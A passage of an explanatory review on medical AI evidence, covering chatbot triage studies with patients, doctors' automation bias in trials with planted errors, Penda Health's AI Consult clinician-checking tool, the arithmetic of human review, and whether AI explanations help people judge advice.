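The results weaken the claim that a chatbot is better than a search engine, at least for the models people used in 2024. They don't support banning patients from using chatbots, because chatbot users' decisions about where to seek care were no worse than the control group's. The experiment also didn't include a group without any source of information, which is the relevant comparison for someone who has no alternative.

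Meta, which makes Llama 3, did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had phased out GPT-4o and that its current models were significantly better at health questions. According to OpenAI's internal data, the current models make fewer errors in potentially urgent situations and are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question.

This reply is plausible and addresses a real cause of the failures. But the figures are the company's own, and a model that asks more questions may still miss the right one. More questions would also not help participants who failed to pick out the right condition when the model had already mentioned it, which was the other half of the problem.

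Nobody appears to have repeated Bean and colleagues' experiment with 2026 models and real participants. Researchers have tested newer models without users, and the models still make dangerous mistakes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three of them on questions about breathing problems. Each model gave 50 responses to high-risk cases. ChatGPT-5.5's advice was not urgent enough in 8% of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash's in 16% and Grok 4.1's in 22%. These rates are a poor guide to what patients would do, since the models in Bean and colleagues' experiment did much better alone than with users.

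### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. The company said the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). But OpenAI also designed it to recommend how urgently a user should follow up with a clinician, which is triage advice. A user who reads that she can wait two days may well wait, despite the disclaimer.

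According to *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*, OpenAI first released ChatGPT Health to a small group of users outside the European Union, Switzerland and the UK, and Americans could choose to connect their medical records. An OpenAI spokesperson told Medical Economics that only a limited number of people could use it, but according to the first independent evaluation, it had reached millions.

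That evaluation, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), used 60 written cases based on 30 scenarios. Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as test results. The team wrote 16 variants of each case, changing the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. This produced 960 responses. In each, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

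ChatGPT Health gave insufficiently urgent advice in 51.6% of emergencies, the result that made headlines. This figure comes from 33 of 64 responses, and all 64 were about only two patients, one with worsening asthma and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 28 of the 32 responses about asthma and five of the 32 about ketoacidosis. It did not underestimate the urgency in any of a separate set of 128 responses about textbook emergencies, such as stroke and meningitis.

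ChatGPT Health recognised classic emergencies but did badly with one kind of asthma attack. Its explanations mentioned that the patient's carbon dioxide was rising, an early sign of failing breathing, but then gave weight to the fact that he could still speak in full sentences. This is a serious fault, because the patient needed urgent care and the tool had identified the warning sign.

The tool recommended more care than necessary in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home, usually a scheduled visit to a doctor. The figure was 95.3% when the tool had only symptoms and history, which is all most people have at home. This weakens the argument that chatbots relieve scarce doctors, since someone who used one because she couldn't get an appointment would often be told to see a doctor anyway.

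Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that reassurance from friends or relatives could change the advice. In borderline cases, the recommended level shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% without one, although nearly all of the shifted advice was still acceptable. More troublingly, when a patient had suicidal thoughts, a message with crisis contacts appeared in all 16 responses if the case contained no test results, and in none of the 16 if it included normal ones. The patient was in the same danger either way, and a user could not have predicted when the message would appear.

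### Was the test fair?

OpenAI objected that people don't use ChatGPT Health this way. Its spokesperson said the tool was built for conversations in which the patient answers follow-up questions, whereas the researchers asked for a single recommendation from a single message.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined this objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, so they gave the same 60 cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original exam-style instructions, the models underestimated the urgency of the four emergency cases 17% of the time. When the cases were written in a patient's ordinary words, the rate was 50% if the models could answer freely and 21% if they had to answer with one letter.

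The format made a large difference, but a more natural format did not make the models look safer. Every free-text answer that counted as a failure was scored as recommending a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but the actual advice was usually to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if some further sign appeared. Two AI programs assigned these answers to the scale's four levels and ignored the conditions attached. A doctor who checked two such answers considered them safe and doubted that the asthma case required an emergency department.

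Fraile Navarro and colleagues make a good case that nobody should quote 52% as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies, but they are careful not to claim that the models are safe. Their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the programs scored it.

Conditional advice also leaves part of the triage to the patient. Across all the cases, 60% of the free-text answers made the more urgent step depend on information the model lacked, such as a blood glucose reading. To follow that advice, the patient needs a glucose meter and has to use it correctly and act on the result. In a real conversation she could report the number and get a clearer answer, but neither study let the conversation continue. If she stops after the first answer, she has to make the final triage decision herself, which participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment did not do well.

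### Whether laypeople can spot bad advice

A patient might still be safe with an unreliable tool if she could tell when it was wrong. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether people can tell, using 300 participants in three experiments. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had a language model answer them too. Four doctors rated 56% of the AI answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low. Participants then read a mixture of doctors' answers, accurate AI answers and inaccurate AI answers.

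Participants could not tell whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer. They guessed right 50% to 53% of the time and were about as confident when wrong as when right. Without knowing the source, they rated the inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers. They also said they were likely to follow potentially harmful advice in the inaccurate answers.

Failing to recognise an AI's style is not dangerous in itself, so the ratings matter more than the guesses, but they also need some caution. Not all of the low-accuracy answers were plainly wrong, because an answer could be put in that group when most of the doctors had rated it only "maybe" accurate. Participants rated the accurate AI answers above the doctors', so they may have had some ability to tell good answers from bad. The doctors' answers were also short forum posts, some of them hard to read, and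 may have been easy to match. Still, if participants could reliably detect inaccurate advice, they would not have trusted it as much as a doctor's.

Shekar and colleagues asked about isolated answers to other people's questions, whereas a patient knows her own body and can notice when an answer doesn't fit. But she often can't check the most important part of the answer. The woman with the swollen calf can tell if the chatbot has mixed up her legs, but not if it has underestimated the risk from her contraceptive pill.

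A chatbot's stated confidence may not help patients spot its mistakes either. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 95.6% of the models' confidence ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies they underestimated.

People's confidence in their own judgement seems to have risen. In 2024, KFF found that half of AI users were not confident they could tell true from false in a chatbot's answers. By 2026, it found that most were confident they could, and that few checked what they had read. KFF may have worded the question differently in the two polls, and chatbots have improved. But participants in Bean and colleagues' study did barely better than chance, which gives little reason to think this confidence is justified.

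### A doctor, better questions or tests with real users

Putting a doctor back in charge could prevent some of these failures, depending on when the doctor steps in and whether they talk to the patient. A doctor who talks to the patient can ask how the headache started and decide which of three suggestions fits, but one who only reviews the transcript can do much less. The person told to rest in a dark room may never reach a doctor, so a doctor at the end of the process would not have helped her. Review before the advice goes out would help, but only if a reviewer is available within minutes.

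A more direct remedy for missing information is for the tool to ask better questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new outpatients. The paper argues for testing whether models ask the key questions before they answer. *CARE-Bench* (2026) similarly notes that the best reply to a vague description of symptoms may be a few well-chosen questions and a brief safety warning, rather than a long answer that mixes home remedies with emergency advice.

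*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, is the largest test of this idea. In it, 13,917 Fitbit app users described their own symptoms to one of five randomly assigned versions of an assistant built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and their accuracy was on average 27.57% higher.

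How the assistant chose its questions made little difference. The two versions that used the standard questions medical students learn had the correct condition among their first five suggestions in 77.5% of cases, compared with 72.1% for the two that chose their own questions. The difference was not significant. A maker may therefore get much of the benefit from a simple list of standard questions, like the one in an older symptom checker.

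These participants had real symptoms, an important advantage over Bean and colleagues' experiment. However, the researchers judged accuracy against diagnoses that participants reported themselves, and only 1,228 people reported one. Breda and colleagues also found that the assistant's lists were more accurate than those of doctors who read the same transcripts, but those doctors could not ask questions of their own.

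The study also scored the assistant's list, not what people did after reading it. It therefore doesn't show whether the assistant would reduce the larger of the two losses in Bean and colleagues' experiment, in which participants saw a relevant condition but left it out of their answer. A longer interview might make such omissions more common if it ended with five equally prominent possible diagnoses. The tool would also have to make the next step clear, for example by putting "have this leg examined today" above the list.

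Only a test with real users can show whether such a change works. Bean and colleagues tried two substitutes, and neither predicted how well people would do. They gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% where its human users scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios.

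This is a reason for caution about much of the evidence on diagnostic assistants, because makers and researchers often rely on exam questions and simulated patients. It also supports part of what Andrew Bean told *The New York Times*, that the burden should not necessarily fall on users to write the perfect question. Makers can't retrain the public, but they can change a tool if ordinary users fail with it in testing.

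User tests can be inexpensive. Bean and colleagues paid 1,298 participants £2.25 each, about £3,000 in total, although writing the scenarios and analysing the answers cost more. A company that releases several models a year could repeat the test before each release, with a control group using a search engine, and publish the results. Regulators could include this test if they made companies publish test results for general chatbots, and patients would still be free to use the products.

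## Whether doctors catch the assistant's mistakes

A doctor who supervises a diagnostic assistant can protect patients only from the mistakes she notices. The most direct test of the doctor-centred view is therefore to give doctors advice that researchers know is wrong and see how they respond.

### A trial with planted errors

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran such a test in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, ordinary reference sources, or both. Half of the doctors received recommendations without errors, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had put serious mistakes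 into three of the six recommendations.

Three doctors who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers for the list of diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed set, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the flawed set.

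These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the flawed set had no planted errors. If doctors did as well on those cases as the other group did, they got the top diagnosis right in only about 62% of the cases with errors. Only about 70% of doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some of those right answers probably came from doctors who never looked at the advice.

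The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap comes from help that only the control group received. But wrong advice probably does harm too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy to significantly below the participants' own baseline.

An error in every second case is also far more than a clinic would tolerate. Since only half the cases had errors, doubling the adjusted gap suggests that a planted error lowered doctors' scores by about 28 points on the case where it appeared. A tool that was wrong in 5% of cases would lower the average score by 1.4 points, and good advice in the other 95% could easily make up for that. So the trial is good evidence that trained doctors miss a tool's mistakes, but we can't conclude much from it about whether their patients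 would be better off without the tool. It also doesn't show that the training was useless, because every doctor had it.

ChatGPT-4o is an old model, but this matters less than usual because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. A later trial with a similar design, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used ChatGPT-5.1 and 72 doctors trained in using AI. All could consult its advice, which contained errors in three of the six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, which the researchers derived from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

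This is promising, but a planted error may be unusually easy for other models to spot, because none of them would have made it. All three models could miss a mistake that arises naturally from a confusing case, and the doctor would then see a green light.

### Trials in which the advice helped

In the best-known early trial, access to GPT-4 neither helped nor harmed doctors' performance much. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors who could use GPT-4 alongside conventional resources with doctors who had only the conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors' median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, but GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors who lacked it. The doctors who had GPT-4 made little use of its better answers.

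One explanation was that they didn't know how to use a chatbot. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, therefore built a version of GPT-4 that analyses a case, sets its diagnoses beside the doctor's, and comments on where the two agree and disagree. They tested it on 70 American doctors, who worked through up to six written cases in an hour. One group of 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, while the other 43 answered first, pasted their answers into the tool, and could then revise them.

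The second group averaged 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% after reading it. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85%. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's score with AI. No doctors revised their answers without AI, so some of the second group's improvement might have come from taking a second look at the case, but that can't explain the scores of the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first.

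Doctors who follow an AI's advice whether it is good or bad could have produced both this result and Qazi and colleagues' seemingly opposite one. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI scored higher than the unaided doctors, so a doctor who copied it without thinking would have done well. In the trial in Pakistan, the same doctor would have got half of the cases wrong.

In the cases where doctors answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps also fell in 12 (about 8%) and rose in 52. The ratio is favourable, but the trial used only six different cases and an AI that happened to be good at them. Across the wider literature, *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that clinicians with a language model do better on average than clinicians alone on several diagnostic measures. The size of the benefit varies by model and type of case, and the studies have a substantial risk of bias.

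### An assistant that checks the clinician

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, reversed the usual roles by using software to check its clinicians' decisions for mistakes. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship and provide the full range of primary care.

The tool, AI Consult, runs in the background. When a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the notes, diagnosis or medication, GPT-4o checks the record and returns a colour. Green means no concern. Yellow adds a comment that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge, but she can still keep her decision. Michigan Public (2026) reported on Njeri, a clinical officer who credits the tool with helping her find an infant's heart defect. She heard the abnormal sound through her stethoscope and said that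 on any other day she would have missed it and the child would have gone home.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda had randomly given half of the clinicians access to AI Consult. Independent doctors then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. The clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

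The benefit was much smaller in the first month, when the reduction in diagnostic errors was 6% and not statistically significant. The software also ran invisibly for clinicians without access, so the team could count the alerts they would have received. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, which suggests that many clinicians who could see the alerts were ignoring them. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its staff, and showed clinicians how they compared with colleagues. Unresolved alerts fell to 20% of visits among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

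OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who rated the visits. Those doctors relied on records of the visits, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write more can improve the record more than the care. Pairs of raters agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained any error.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reported a larger randomised trial of the effect on patients in June 2026, with 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool but was compatible with no effect. Experts again gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of clinicians who had the tool. These results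 suggest that the tool improved clinicians' decisions and notes, but it is not yet known whether it improved patients' health, because treatment failure was too rare for the trial to detect a small benefit.

In the same trial, an expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel considered the clinician's choice unjustified in 716 cases. Only 82 alerts were rated below "mostly safe and appropriate", so at least 634 of the unjustified choices came after sound advice.

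So these clinicians' main problem was probably that they relied on the assistant too little, whereas the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' study relied on it too much. Timing may be one reason. An alert at Penda contradicts something the clinician has already decided and perhaps told the patient, but the doctors in Pakistan could read a ready answer while they were still thinking about the case.

Pushing clinicians to clear every alert would be a mistake. In the 2025 study, independent raters found a diagnostic error in 46% of the cases where a clinician left a red alert about the diagnosis unresolved. They found no error in the other 54%, so ignoring the alert may have been reasonable in those cases. Penda ranked its clinicians by how many alerts they left unresolved, which rewards them as much for following a bad alert as for following a good one.

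### Why errors get past a reviewer

Anchoring is one reason doctors miss the assistant's mistakes. A doctor who reads "muscle strain" first may ask about tennis and forget to ask about the contraceptive pill. The effect has been easiest to demonstrate with images. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On mammograms with a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. These numbers don't carry over to practice, because the researchers made up the suggestions and 30% is a high error rate, but even very experienced radiologists were vulnerable to the effect.

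*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* provides some evidence against widespread anchoring in real clinics. In a trial of a chatbot called PreA, researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied its assessments into their notes. They could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is reassuring about copying, but it doesn't show that the doctors caught mistakes, since a doctor who ignored the chatbot altogether would have written the same notes.

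Time pressure makes checking harder. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research showing that people are especially likely to skip checking for themselves when they have a lot on their minds. In another trial, faulty AI lowered clinicians' accuracy. Rohan Khera of Yale and colleagues wrote in an editorial on that trial that the usual pressures of practice would probably compound such errors, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. This is a concern for asynchronous review, whose main attraction is that it takes less of a doctor's time.

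Mistakes are also harder to notice when they are rare. If a tool is wrong in 2% of cases and the doctor catches half of its mistakes, she finds one in every 100 messages she reads. The other 99 times, checking seems like wasted effort. Rare errors do less harm in total, though. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 2.3% of 5,264 readings. With its help, pathologists went from a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 9.1% of readings and became less accurate in 0.6%. That trade would be worthwhile even with few reviewers, but the figures don't measure how alert those pathologists would be after a year of nearly perfect advice.

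Omissions are especially hard to notice in notes written by language models because the writing is so fluent. A note that never mentions the pill can still read as a complete account of a sore calf. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects published figures on how often people notice such gaps. In one study with planted errors, doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and a similar share of the outright errors. In another, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of the omissions. Putting the transcript next to the note, as g-AMIE does, is therefore sensible, but doctors could still miss about half of the omissions.

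Doctors who diagnose less may become worse at recognising a bad diagnosis. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who use a model only to get answers may lose the ability to list possible conditions and pick out the dangerous ones. Much of the support for this concern comes from opinion papers and surveys. Agweyu and colleagues share it and call for research on which designs preserve clinicians' skills.

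The Penda data suggest the opposite, at least in the short run. Among clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits in which at least one first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. Korom and colleagues think the clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes before the software flagged them. They may also have been learning what to write to avoid a red result. Switching the software off for a while and comparing the two groups would show whether the clinicians' own skill had improved, but the study, which lasted less than three months, didn't include this test. A tool that comments on a clinician's decision still requires her to make one, so it seems less likely to erode her skill than a tool that makes the decision for her to approve.

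### Deciding before seeing the answer

One precaution is for doctors to write down their own diagnosis before seeing the assistant's. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used this order with 46 dermatology doctors. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the answer and sources given by an assistant called CORA and could change their own answer. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

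When doctors had the right answer and CORA had the wrong one, they kept their own in 31 of 48 cases (65%). Having already committed to an answer therefore did not fully protect them from CORA's mistakes, and they gave up the right answer much more often when CORA's sources seemed to support the wrong one.

The published counts also imply that the doctor and the assistant were both wrong at first 44 times, and that none of those doctors ended up with the right answer. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader makes care safer only if it doesn't fail on the same cases as the first. Here the failures overlapped a good deal. The doctors' first answers were wrong on 48% of the occasions when CORA was wrong, but only 27% of the occasions when it was right. The same questions tended to be hard for both, which makes each less useful for catching the other's mistakes.

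Everett and colleagues compared the two orders and found no significant difference in overall scores, though their trial could reliably detect only a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher. This is a weak argument for showing it first, because anchoring on an adviser that is usually right will raise scores, and the harm appears only when the adviser is wrong. None of these trials both planted errors and varied the order, which would be needed to settle whether seeing the AI's answer first makes doctors miss more of its mistakes.

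Putting the doctor first also created a less familiar problem. In the study, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the tool together with the case. The AI's supposedly independent list then contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first, even though the model had been instructed to disregard the doctor's answers. A doctor who mistakes this for independent confirmation will become more confident for no good reason, so a clinic that wants two opinions should have the software finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

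Telling doctors to think harder has a poor record of reducing errors. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu tried to get doctors in Japan to calibrate their trust in an AI history-taking system, but the doctors' diagnoses of 20 cases did not become significantly more accurate. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites an earlier trial in which medical students learned cognitive forcing, a set of techniques for interrupting one's own snap judgements, but made no fewer diagnostic errors.

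The better reason for doctors to write down their own diagnosis first is that it shows when they disagree with the assistant. If the doctor suspects a clot and the assistant suggests a strain, that is a reason to look at the case again, and the clinic has a record of which diagnosis was right. But working out a diagnosis from every transcript takes up some of the time that asynchronous review was supposed to save.

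### The arithmetic of review

Whether review reduces errors depends on how many mistakes the reviewer fixes and how many she adds. Let *e* be the tool's error rate and *r* the share of cases that a doctor reviews. Let *c* be the share of reviewed errors that she catches and corrects, and *f* the share of reviewed correct outputs that she spoils. Then:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *rc*) + (1 − *e*)*rf*

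The first term counts the tool's mistakes that survive, and the second counts the new ones.

Suppose the tool is wrong in 10% of cases, and the doctor reviews 73% of cases and catches half of the errors in those. The 73% is the share of returned surveys in the Boston study in which the treating doctor had been able to see AMIE's material.

| Correct outputs that the doctor spoils (*f*) | Tool's errors that survive | New errors | Final error rate |
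|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.35% | 1.3% | 7.7% |
| 6% | 6.35% | 3.9% | 10.3% |

In the second row, patients would be slightly better off without any review, even though the doctor catches half of the mistakes she sees. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so she has nine times as many chances to overrule a correct output as to fix a wrong one.

Review lowers the error rate only when *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. The share of cases reviewed affects how much good or harm review does, but not which of the two it does. With *c* at 50%, the doctor in the example must spoil fewer than 5.6% of correct outputs for her review to help. If the maker cuts the tool's error rate to 2%, that limit falls to about 1%. A reviewer therefore needs more restraint as the tool improves, which may partly explain why doctors' edits to g-AMIE's diagnoses did more harm than good.

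Chanda and colleagues' counts allow a rough check with real doctors. CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, so *e* was 12.5%. The doctors' final answer was right in 31 of those 92, so *c* was 34%. Their final answer was wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions in which CORA was right, so *f* was about 10%. Overall, the doctors' final error rate was 17.4%, much lower than the 29.2% they had alone but higher than CORA's 12.5%.

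These results don't show that doctors should stop checking. The exam questions came from public collections, the model may have seen some of them in training, and the doctors weren't asked to approve a message to a patient. But evidence that doctors do better with AI doesn't show that AI is safer with doctors, though people often cite it as if it did.

The formula may also explain why Penda's reversed arrangement, in which the tool checks the clinician, did comparatively well. Independent raters judged that clinicians without the tool made diagnostic errors in roughly 35% of visits. At that rate, a checker that fixed only a fifth of the errors would still help if it spoiled fewer than about 10% of the correct decisions. If a doctor instead checked a tool that was wrong in 10% of cases, and fixed a fifth of its errors, the doctor could spoil no more than about 2% of its correct decisions before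 doing more harm than good.

The formula counts every mistake equally, so a clinic should work out *c* and *f* separately for dangerous conditions, where catching an error is worth many false alarms.

### Which arrangements have evidence behind them

The best evidence from real clinics is for software that checks a clinician's own decisions. When the check runs seems to matter a lot. An earlier version of AI Consult ran only when clinicians asked for it, and they used it in about 60% of visits. Penda also tried running the check when a patient was leaving for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps and was uncomfortable changing them. Experts judged that clinicians with limited training made better decisions with the software. This benefit may not extend to specialists who make fewer mistakes, and the randomised trial did not find that patients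 were healthier.

Most of the evidence on doctors who consult an assistant while making their own diagnosis comes from written cases, and the results are good on average. This supports using an accurate assistant, but it gives much less reason to think that a doctor will notice when the assistant is wrong. The tests with planted errors suggest that she often won't. Writing down her own diagnosis first is a reasonable precaution, mainly because it shows where she and the assistant disagree.

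The doctor-centred view relies most on having a doctor read and approve a finished draft, which is the arrangement with the least evidence. There are still good reasons to involve her, such as arranging follow-up and answering to the patient. But a clinic that claims her review as a safety measure ought to know her catch rate, *c*. It could measure this by mixing drafts with known errors among the real ones and withdrawing them before any patient sees them. If the doctors caught the errors in 50 of 100 such drafts, the clinic would know *c* to within about ten percentage points. Because the catch rate doesn't measure how much good advice the doctors spoil, the clinic would also need other clinicians to judge a sample of the doctors' edits without knowing which version came first.

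## Whether explanations and stated confidence help people judge advice

If doctors and patients miss an assistant's mistakes, its maker could try to make the mistakes easier to see by having the tool explain each suggestion or give a confidence level. The maker-centred view relies heavily on such displays, but they improve people's judgement only if they widen the gap between how often people follow correct and incorrect advice.

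An experiment that reports a single accuracy figure can't show whether explanations or stated confidence help people judge advice, because people who simply follow an accurate tool more often will also score higher. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations helped, but all the advice was correct, so it couldn't have misled anyone.

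### The same explanation for laypeople and doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) did separate the two cases. The AI in the study classified photographs rather than symptoms, but the experiment is relevant because it varied how the AI presented its advice while holding the AI's accuracy constant.

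In the first part, 623 people without medical training each classified 12 photographs as melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or an ordinary mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Some participants saw only its answer and confidence. Others saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the answer, similar photographs with the same label, or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V. The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy changed with the AI's help.

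| What people saw with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Compared with confidence alone, the written explanation increased both the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice by roughly half. People followed the AI more whether it was right or wrong, and the explanation has the best result in the last column because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same for a less accurate tool, the explanation would do more harm than good once the tool was right less than about 58% of the time.

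Laypeople also didn't seem to respond to the quality of the reasoning. When the AI was right, they did better with written explanations than with heat maps or similar photographs, and this advantage was more noticeable for explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor.

In the second part, 153 primary care doctors had a harder task. They saw photographs of many skin conditions and typed in up to three diagnoses for each. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without help, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice made almost no difference to their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his department, Columbia DBMI, lead author Orson Xu suggests that an expert can test an explanation against what she already knows, while for a less experienced user "the explanation itself may become part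 of the evidence".

The result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the doctors were right only 11.5% of the time and so had few right answers to lose to bad advice, whereas the laypeople started at about 70%. To make a fairer comparison, Xu and colleagues gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. More of the students were "deferential", meaning they were right only when the AI was right. But this label also fits someone who doesn't recognise the disease and would have been wrong anyway. Clinical training probably protects people to some extent, but the study can't show how much of the difference came from judging the advice better.

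The doctors gained least from the written explanations, although the differences between displays were not statistically significant. The explanations may still have helped doctors judge how likely they were to be right, since the correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. That would be useful even if their first guesses were no better, because a doctor who knows she is unsure can order a test or call a colleague.

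Doctors can resist wrong advice without judging advice well. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment with dermatologists. When their own diagnosis was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their own 85.6% of the time. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 10% of the time. So they were slightly more likely to give up a right diagnosis than a wrong one. They avoided most of the AI's mistakes mainly by ignoring its advice, and a better explanation of its correct advice might have helped them.

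### Explanations that reveal a fault

Explanations should be most useful when they show that a tool is reasoning badly. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked clinicians to identify pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease in nine written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, and they deliberately biased some of the AI models. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

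Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they used an ordinary model with its explanations, but fell when they used biased models. The biased models' explanations showed that they were using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that this did not help the clinicians recover from the drop in accuracy. To benefit from such an explanation, a clinician has to notice the odd feature and conclude that the prediction is worthless. She may instead suppose that the software has found something she can't see.

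Results from other experiments with specialists are more encouraging but mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with an explanation as well, though the gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, but 20 of them got worse. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes an experiment in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. So explanations can help people who have the knowledge to assess them.

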